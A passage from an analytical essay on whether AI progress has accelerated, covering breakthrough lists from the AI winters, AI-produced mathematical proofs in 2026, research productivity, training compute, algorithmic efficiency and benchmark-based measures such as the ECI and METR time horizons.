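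The two averages are weak evidence that breakthroughs came as often during the slump as they do now, because the average gap is the time from the first event to the last, divided by the number of gaps. The dates in between don't affect it. For example, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a way to train programs on human preferences in 2017. If Morris's third turning point is moved back to that year, two events fall in the same year and a seven-year gap follows, but the average is still 4.0.

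Adding or removing an event changes the averages much more. Morris's average rises to 5.0 without o1 and falls to 3.0 if one event is added, such as the 2020 version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The first date on Wissner-Gross's list, 1994, is also doubtful. Dictation programs were still quite limited in the 1990s, and Microsoft's researchers did not report matching human transcribers on ordinary telephone conversations until 2016. Without that entry, his average rises to 4.5.

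Even if everyone agreed about the events, there would be too few of them to show whether the pace has changed. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every four years. The chance that the next one comes within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/4). For two years that is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. With three gaps, the chance that at least one of them is two years or less is 78%. A steady process would usually produce a gap as short as the one from 2022 to 2024 on Morris's list, so that gap is no sign of acceleration.

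Long gaps are just as easy to misread. Wissner-Gross's list has nothing between 1997 and 2005, which could be taken for a winter. Yet at the same constant rate, a list with five gaps has a 52% chance of including one of eight years or more, though any given gap has only a 14% chance of lasting that long. On the same assumptions, the usual 95% range for the true average gap is about 2 to 13 years for Wissner-Gross's feats and about 1.7 to 19 years for Morris's turning points. The rate could have doubled or halved without being detectable from either list. To have a good chance of noticing that the average gap had halved, one would need more than thirty gaps from each period.

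The two lists also count different things, since Wissner-Gross counted feats and Morris counted changes in how people build models. Dating each of Wissner-Gross's feats by its algorithm instead puts all six between 1983 and 1992, an average of 1.8 years apart, with four after 1986. By those dates, the busy period was the start of the winter. This comparison is no fairer, because he chose the algorithms for what they later led to, but it shows that the apparent pace depends heavily on whether an idea is dated to when someone has it or to when it finally works. The ten advances in the table of winter methods average 2.2 years apart simply because the standard for inclusion was lower.

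### Were the ideas waiting for data?

Wissner-Gross and Morris both made their lists to argue that the pace of AI depends more on new data than on new ideas. Wissner-Gross reasoned that since the algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three, a lack of data had probably held up the breakthroughs. Morris matched each of his turning points with the first large-scale use of a source of data. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and the transformer made it practical to learn from the text of the web. The next sources were people's judgements of answers and then "verifiers", programs such as calculators that can check whether an answer is right. He thinks the underlying learning methods all existed by the 1990s.

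If they are right, the winter's researchers had the ideas but not the data, so the small number of feats they produced is a poor measure of their ability. The history of speech recognition and machine translation offers some support for this, since IBM's statistical methods needed far more text than most people had. Morris also cites a group that spent about a year redesigning a non-transformer network until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He concludes that if nobody had invented the transformer, someone would have found another way to use the web's text.

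The dataset ages in Wissner-Gross's table are weaker evidence than they look. People often build a dataset because the rest of a project is nearly ready, so the dataset is usually new when the project succeeds. He dated Watson's documents from their latest update, a year before the contest, although Wikipedia had been online for ten years. He also treated a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games as Deep Blue's key dataset, but the machine won mainly by brute-force search.

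He also left computing power out of the comparison. AlexNet needed ImageNet, but Haigh notes that it also needed graphics processors, which made large amounts of parallel calculation cheap. An algorithm may have sat unused for 25 years because computers were too slow, data was too scarce or both, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. In each case, the date of a feat is a poor guide to when researchers had the idea behind it.

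### A longer list of insights

A longer list would reduce the statistical problem. The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a forecasting model on a list of major technical insights from the history of AI, each at least as significant as LSTM, a neural network with a memory that was introduced in 1997. The group fitted a straight line to the number of insights since 1945. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, explains the model in a review of forecasts.

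The model's users guess what fraction of the insights needed for general AI (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) people have already found. If the line starts at zero in 1945 and researchers have found a fraction *f* of the insights after *T* years, finding the rest will take *T*(1/*f* − 1) years. In 2026, *T* is 81, so a guess of nine-tenths gives 9 more years, a half gives 81, and a tenth gives 729. The total number of insights doesn't affect the result, because doubling it would double both the number left to find and the rate at which people find them.

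A user with no particular guess can choose a Pareto distribution instead, which leaves a substantial chance that people will need many times the insights they have now. Using the model's output, Epoch AI estimated an 8% chance of general AI by 2050 and a median date beyond the year 3000. Its staff did not find this persuasive, and when they weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% of the total.

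The model can't show that winters made no difference, because it assumes a steady rate. A straight line will also fit a running total fairly well even if the rate varies, because the total can only go up. Epoch AI gives reasons to expect the true line to bend either way: down, because researchers may have found the easiest insights first, or up, because more money and people might speed up discovery. The model also leaves out improvement that comes only from using more computing power, which accounts for a good deal of recent progress.

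### Late recognition and hindsight

Few researchers in 2000 would have chosen LSTM, then three years old, as the standard for a major insight, as the Median Group does. It gained that reputation in the 2010s, when large companies used it for speech recognition and translation. Every list of breakthroughs from the winter has this problem, because the people who write it already know which ideas succeeded.

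Haigh gives several examples of how different the field looked at the time. When he and two fellow students profiled Manchester University's AI group in 1994, its professor called neural networks the "most recent" of AI's few successes, although Rosenblatt had built one in the 1950s. The standard textbook of the 1990s, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gave neural networks one of its 27 chapters and emphasized probabilistic methods. A 1996 textbook chapter listed artificial life, the attempt to create evolving populations of programs, as one of the three main approaches, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. The artificial life movement soon faded. A careful observer listing breakthroughs in those years might well have included it and left out convolutional networks.

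Recognition was often slow even for work that succeeded. Pearl published his main book on Bayesian networks in 1988 and received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2011. Neural networks were briefly popular in the mid-1990s but remained marginal until the 2010s. In 2009, Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students spent a few months at Microsoft applying them to speech recognition, and matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade.

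Even dating an idea can be hard. The *Timeline of machine learning* credits the general mathematical method behind backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. Paul Werbos laid the foundations for using it in neural networks in his 1974 dissertation, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in a 1986 article. Depending on which work you count, one of the field's most important ideas dates from the disputed winter of the 1970s or from the height of the expert-systems boom. Convolutional networks are also hard to date. Kunihiko Fukushima published an ancestor of them in 1980, Yann LeCun trained them with backpropagation in 1989, and most people outside the field first heard of them after AlexNet.

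These delays make it hard to compare the winters with the present. If a method's importance takes ten or twenty years to become clear, any list made now will leave out some important methods from the past few years. But recent events are also easier to remember than old ones, and journalists now cover releases that would have attracted little notice in 1995, which tends to make lists favor the present. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Slow recognition affects lists of feats less, because people usually know immediately when a program has beaten a champion or solved a famous problem.

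### The mathematical results of 2026

AI breakthroughs have recently come much closer together, most obviously in mathematics. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) dates the start of this run to 20 May, when a language model solved a fairly famous open problem for the first time. The table lists some of the main results up to late November.

| Date in 2026 | Result |
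|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI's model settles Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart |
| September | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases hundreds of results, including the Unique Games Conjecture, about how closely programs can approximate the best answer to many hard problems |
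| By 8 November | An AI proves the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which rules out one class of large speed-ups from quantum computers |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed |
| 23 November | Anthropic and then OpenAI prove VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem |
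| 24 November | OpenAI proves the exact exponent of matrix multiplication |

The matrix result is the easiest to explain, and it can be compared with a long record of human attempts. A matrix here is a square table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers, so two-by-two matrices take 8. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7, though it needs some extra additions. The saving grows with size, because one can cut a big matrix into quarters, treat it as a two-by-two matrix of smaller ones, and repeat this on each smaller one. With 1,024 rows there are ten rounds of halving, and the number of multiplications falls from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million. In general, the number of multiplications grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.81 instead of 3.

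Mathematicians wanted to know how low that power, or exponent, could go. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reduced it to about 2.376, and over the next 34 years others lowered it by only about 0.004 more. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI reduced it to 9/4, or 2.25, in one step. Seven weeks later the AI proved that no method can do better. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, found the proof of a limit even more shocking than the new exponent. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

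The seven dates in the table are about a month apart on average, and the last three fall within five days. Human mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced them in 2000. AI helped solve two more, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, between September and November. In the spring of 2025, Morris had cited language models' 5% score on a new mathematical olympiad exam as a reason to doubt the companies' announcements.

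These are feats by AI, not new ways for machines to learn. The proofs add to what mathematicians know about prime numbers, fluids or the limits of computation, but they don't change how anyone trains a model. Even the matrix result doesn't by itself reduce the computation needed for training, although matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's computing time. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices grow without limit, and the record-setting methods since the 1980s have been impractical at the sizes people use. The results therefore belong on a list like Wissner-Gross's rather than one like Morris's. Feats in mathematics have come much faster in 2026, but that isn't evidence that new learning methods are arriving more often than they did in 1990.

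The feats fit Morris's account of what happened in 2024. Reasoning models learn from answers that a program can check, and mathematics is unusually easy to check. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Counting from o1, the delay between method and feat was about two years, far shorter than the 18 years Wissner-Gross found. But Morris traces the learning method itself to 1992, which would make the delay 34 years.

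The calculation about random arrivals also requires independent events, which these results are not. A few closely related models produced most of them, so one advance in training may lie behind many of the proofs. The problem is obvious in the October release, where hundreds of results share a date and so have no gaps between them. There is also no agreed total. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 big results, while Williams gives 706.

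The dates partly reflect decisions about when to publish. OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture is dated 23 September but came out with the rest on 6 October. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Two companies racing each other will publish in bursts, whatever the pace of their research.

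People also contributed much more to some results than to others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. By his account, described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier setting and then guided the work towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end.

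His proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly, proves that statement and runs without errors, and they checked the proof with several independent programs. The proof is certainly correct, but nobody understands it yet. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected mathematicians to be unsatisfied with the code alone. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson, her husband, that OpenAI's proof read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". Until people have analysed such proofs, they can count the problems that AI has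 solved but not the new mathematical ideas in the solutions.

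## Does each advance now take more research and computing than before?

Lists of breakthroughs don't show how much research and computing each one took. A field can keep a steady pace for decades while each researcher contributes less and less, as long as it keeps hiring. In machine learning, improving on the best existing systems takes far more computing than it used to, and probably more research. But the computing needed to match an existing system falls several-fold every year.

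### Research productivity

Economists who study innovation split the rate of progress into two parts:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

Effort usually means the number of researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 8% a year, and thirty years later 8,000 researchers are still improving it by 8% a year. Its users would notice no change in the pace of progress, but research productivity would have fallen to one eighth of its original level.

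Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, studied a range of industries, products and firms and found that research productivity was falling everywhere they looked. One example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the time they wrote, maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doubling had not slowed, because the number of researchers grew fast enough to offset their falling productivity.

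Tamay Besiroglu applied the idea to machine learning in 2020. He compared progress on 93 benchmarks with the research effort behind it and concluded that productivity was falling there too.

The result depends on how one measures progress. A discussion published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economics organisation, uses crop yields as an example. If the same research effort adds the same amount of grain per hectare every year, percentage growth must slow. Growth that starts at 1.5% a year falls to 1.0% by the time yields have risen by half. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling productivity, because models of economic growth work in percentages. Others point out that the researchers are still adding just as much grain.

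Research productivity is especially hard to measure with benchmarks because they have no natural unit of progress. Suppose a year's research cuts a program's error rate from 20% to 10%, and the same effort the next year cuts it to 5%. Productivity has halved if progress is measured in percentage points, but hasn't changed if it is measured by the share of errors eliminated.

Effort is also hard to measure. Few researchers work on only one benchmark, and if ten teams try the same idea at once, output per researcher falls even though ideas are no harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts that returns to research have declined but disputes the usual explanation that ideas are getting harder to find.

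### Papers, patents and computers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compiled measures of AI research covering about five decades. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. Over a decade, computing resources grew about 32-fold and the yearly number of papers about twofold.

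They explain the difference with a standard formula from economics:

output = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

Here *K* is the stock of computing, *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is a constant. The exponents, 0.2 for computing and 0.8 for researchers, come from American statistics showing that research firms spend about 80% of the value they add on pay. If computing grows 32-fold and the number of researchers stays the same, output doubles, because 32^0.2 is 2. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is the same increase as four doublings of computing.

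The formula fits the long series fairly well with *A* held constant, which would mean that a given combination of people and computers produces about as much as it ever did. Bloom and colleagues' method would show productivity falling on the same numbers, because output grows by a similar percentage each year while the number of people and computers keeps rising. The formula's predictions for papers and patents were mostly too low in the early decades and usually too high in the last one, while the reverse was true for benchmark scores.

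Counts of papers are a poor measure of progress, since a trivial paper counts as much as the one that introduced the transformer. So Douglas and Verstyuk also built an index from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, much as a stock-market index combines share prices. It doubled every two and a half to three years. Their formula assumes that AI's share of all computing is constant, but they suspect it has risen. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

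They also remark that the supposed winters of 1974–1980 and 1987–2000 do not look like outliers. This is weak evidence that research carried on as normal, because they have only one figure per decade before 2000, and a slump could begin and end between two of them. The benchmark index is no help, because its 14 yearly values all come from the past two decades. The yearly chess ratings are better evidence of progress during a winter, though only for chess.

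### Smaller steps on each benchmark

*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) starts with speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Each new record in a game tends to beat the last by less, and the improvements shrink in a regular way. The paper then looks for the same pattern in 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, up to November 2021.

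To compare improvements at different error rates, they used the logarithm of the odds of an error. On this scale, going from 2% errors to 1% counts as much as going from 20% to 11%. They found that the *n*th improvement on a benchmark is typically about *n*^−0.57 times as large as the first. The table applies this to a benchmark on which the best program starts with 50% errors and the first improvement is one unit on the scale.

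| Improvement | Size compared with the first | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 27% |
| 2nd | 0.67 | 16% |
| 3rd | 0.53 | 10% |
| 4th | 0.45 | 7% |

By the tenth improvement, the typical step is about a quarter the size of the first. With a power of −0.57, the sum of the steps still grows without limit. If the power were below −1, the sum would be finite and the error rate would level off above zero. Erdil and Sevilla took this as a sign that most benchmarks were still far from their limits, though they doubted that the trend could continue all the way to zero errors. They estimated that a step ten times the recent size comes about once in 50 improvements.

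These figures show only the size of the steps, because Erdil and Sevilla did not count the researchers or computing behind each record. Small steps late in a benchmark's life may mean that progress has become harder, or that a popular benchmark attracts more teams, who publish every slight gain. The data are also old for this field, ending a year before the release of ChatGPT.

### How much computing goes into training

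The amount of computing used has been easier to track, at least until recently. Douglas and Verstyuk quote a 2022 study of notable models by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, which found that training compute began growing much faster around 2010. Two later estimates are close to this faster rate.

| Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 18 months | 1.6-fold |
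| 2010–2022 | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Estimate from 2024 | 6 months | 4.1-fold |
| Estimate from May 2025 | 7 months | 3.5-fold |

At the old rate, computing doubled eight times in twelve years, so the best-equipped researchers at the end of the 1990s could use about 256 times as much as those at the start of the late-1980s winter. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled 24 times, growing almost 17-million-fold. From late 2015 the largest models formed a separate group that used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as models on the existing trend, but their computing then doubled more slowly, every ten months.

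Douglas and Verstyuk found that the stock of computing in the American economy grew almost entirely because computers got cheaper, but now much more of the growth in computing for AI training comes from higher spending. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) calculates that training computing grows 3.5-fold a year by multiplying a 2.6-fold yearly rise in spending by a 1.35-fold improvement in the computing that a dollar buys. If spending keeps rising at that rate, a training run will cost nearly 18 times as much after three years.

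The trend became harder to interpret in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Epoch AI's staff expected compute to rise again with GPT-6. Any growth rate for 2026 is uncertain because outsiders often don't know how much compute a model used.

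### Reaching the same level with less

People also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data. If this year's methods need a quarter of the compute that last year's needed to reach the same score, efficiency has improved fourfold.

Researchers usually estimate the rate either by choosing a score and measuring how fast the least compute used to reach it fell over time, or by fitting a formula that predicts a model's score from its compute and its date.

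In an early estimate from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt well-known image-recognition models and found that matching AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues studied more than 200 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year, or 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about 10-million-fold in roughly the same period, so most of the improvement still came from using more compute.

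More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. The main figures from four studies ranged from threefold to 16-fold a year. His own best guess was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between twofold and 50-fold, but he said his guess might easily change.

He had good reasons to be cautious. His 2024 study assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Simply comparing two models can also give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would improve 244-million-fold in a year.

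Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can inflate the estimates too. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. But distillation requires training the larger model first, and researchers usually leave that compute out of the small model's total.

Ho still thinks the rate is probably at least several-fold a year, because different methods support that conclusion. Things may also have changed since he wrote. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

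### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho himself found it hard to believe that researchers are inventing better methods all the time, as a tenfold yearly improvement suggests. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not very different.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers trained small language models, changing one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network with a memory, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

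Researchers trained networks of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives an early transformer about a 352-fold advantage.

The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing the compute budget better between model size and training text. Around 2020, developers were advised to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change brought another 3.7-fold gain by 2023, and the rest of the innovations a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying the three figures gives roughly 3,400 (3,360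 before rounding).

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better division of the budget account for 88% of that total. Much of what looked like steady invention may therefore have been two ideas becoming more valuable as companies spent more. Someone with a small computer benefited far less. At a budget of 10¹⁶ calculations, tiny by current standards, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from Moore's Law over ten years.

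If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a company every year trains a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word, without changing the design. The model's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, which falls further behind at each new size, but doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because the model is about twice as efficient as the transformer at every size.

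The distortion may matter less inside the companies. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, points out that it is small if one compares each method with a recent one. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. The distortion can be larger in estimates that go back to 2012.

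An obvious weakness of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues is their very small scale. Their LSTMs used fewer than 10¹⁷ calculations, while the 2023 budget was 1.3 × 10²², more than 100,000 times as many. Extrapolating that far turns a slight error in a curve's slope into a large error in the result. Their total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and they barely tested improvements in data.

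Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of publicly available designs and training text from 2019 to 2025, such as an old design with new text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For models trained with 10¹⁹ calculations, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is far below Ho's best guess, but the experiment was small and left out post-training. The results support Jack Morris's view that new data has mattered more than new ideas.

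Whether research is getting harder depends on how these gains compare with the effort behind them. Economists can compare the two by asking how much efficiency rises when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If efficiency also doubles, the returns to research are 1, and if it quadruples they are 2. The estimates Epoch AI reports are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. With returns of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. With returns of 2, it takes about 1.4 times as much. The formula assumes that each doubling takes more research than the last, so the data can show only how quickly that amount rises.

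Ho thinks these estimates of returns need two corrections, one upward and one downward. They are based on efficiency improving threefold a year, and a faster rate would mean higher returns. But they also include gains that may have come from larger training runs rather than from research, and removing those would lower the returns. In *Updates from METR report* (November 2026), Davidson concluded from the latest progress that doubling research effort achieves more than he had thought. He added that the difference is small if most of the speed-up came from AI systems doing some of the research.

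## Has progress sped up since 2024?

Machine learning results in mathematics and programming have fairly clearly been arriving faster since 2024. On combined scores from many benchmarks, the best models improved almost twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 as in the previous two years. Internal figures from two leading companies suggest a second speed-up in late 2025 and 2026. Public combined scores show Anthropic's models improving faster from late 2025, but no second speed-up in the best scores across the industry. People disagree about the causes of both speed-ups.

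### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks saturate too soon to show a change of pace. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many short records into one long one. They give each model a single number for its ability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, *D*, and another, *a*, for how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

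score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model's score plotted against its ability makes an S-shaped curve. The score is close to 0% when the model's ability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and close to 100% when ability is far above difficulty. Suppose three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 take an easy benchmark of difficulty 1 and a hard one of difficulty 3, and *a* is 2 for both benchmarks.

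| Model | Ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Middle | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Newest | 3 | 98% | 50% |

Ability rises by the same amount in both steps, but scores on the easy benchmark rise by 38 points and then 10, while scores on the hard one rise by 10 and then 38. Suppose the oldest model had taken only the easy benchmark and the newest only the hard one. Both would have scored 50%. But the middle model took both, and its scores show that the hard benchmark is two units harder than the easy one, so the newest model's ability must be two units higher than the oldest's.

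Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and used a program to find the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing those scores. The fit would be just as good if every ability and difficulty were ten units higher, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's published version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points.

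No single number can fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues accept this limitation to keep their method simple, and their ranking broadly matches what people who use the models would expect.

### The break in 2024

On the original scale, the best models gained an average of 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimated that the rate rose in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. Using the ECI, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration beginning the same month, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

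The earlier slope is less certain than the later one. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 (March 2023) is 115 to 133, a span of more than two years' progress at the old rate. Its range for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) is only 152 to 158. The spring breakpoint is also a little odd, since OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until September 2024. But a breakpoint analysis fits two connected straight lines, so it cannot show a sudden jump. A jump in the autumn would make the second line steeper and could move the breakpoint back to the spring.

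Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a definite date. The records were the ECI, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizons that METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, calculates from software tasks.

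Three of the four had sped up, and those three were best described by two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test can't show whether the pace stepped up once or is still rising. The staff also checked that more frequent model releases had not created the effect.

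A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This suits them to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. These results do not show that models improved faster at work that is hard to check.

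An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, questions whether such slopes have a precise meaning. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the spacing depends on the statistician's assumptions, so going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Stretching the whole scale evenly would change both slopes in proportion, but stretching it unevenly could change whether progress appears to speed up. If models in three successive years score 1, 2 and 4, progress is accelerating, but on a logarithmic scale the same models score 0, 1 and 2 and progress is steady. The essay adds that people design benchmarks around the models they have. The ECI and METR's time horizons might therefore both steepen in 2024 because they share a flaw, in which case neither would confirm the other.

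This is a good reason to distrust the 90% figure, but a weaker reason to doubt that anything changed, because respacing the scale can't change which of two models is ahead. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 two days apart in April 2025, and they scored 137 and 147 respectively.

In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of posts, that the break of 2024 happened at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of this claim.

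| Company | From | To | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 (December 2024) | 23 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 15 |
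| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 |

OpenAI's scores barely rose for a year, jumped when its models began to use reasoning, and then rose about 10 points a year. Anthropic's rose at a roughly steady pace throughout. These rates are rough, since each depends on only two scores, but they support nostalgebraist's argument. They also suggest that much of the well-known doubling was one large jump at one company, which then held the lead for a while.

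### Time horizons

METR's measure has a more natural unit, time. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures against the logarithm of task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

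Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish much sooner.

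METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024 but had data on only six models. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which recent models' horizons doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold a year. The trend for models released in 2025 alone was about as fast. Epoch AI estimates a smaller change, a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

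In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in METR's human task times never moved the doubling time by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift every model's horizon by the same proportion, leaving the doubling time unchanged. But if METR gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

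A tenfold increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

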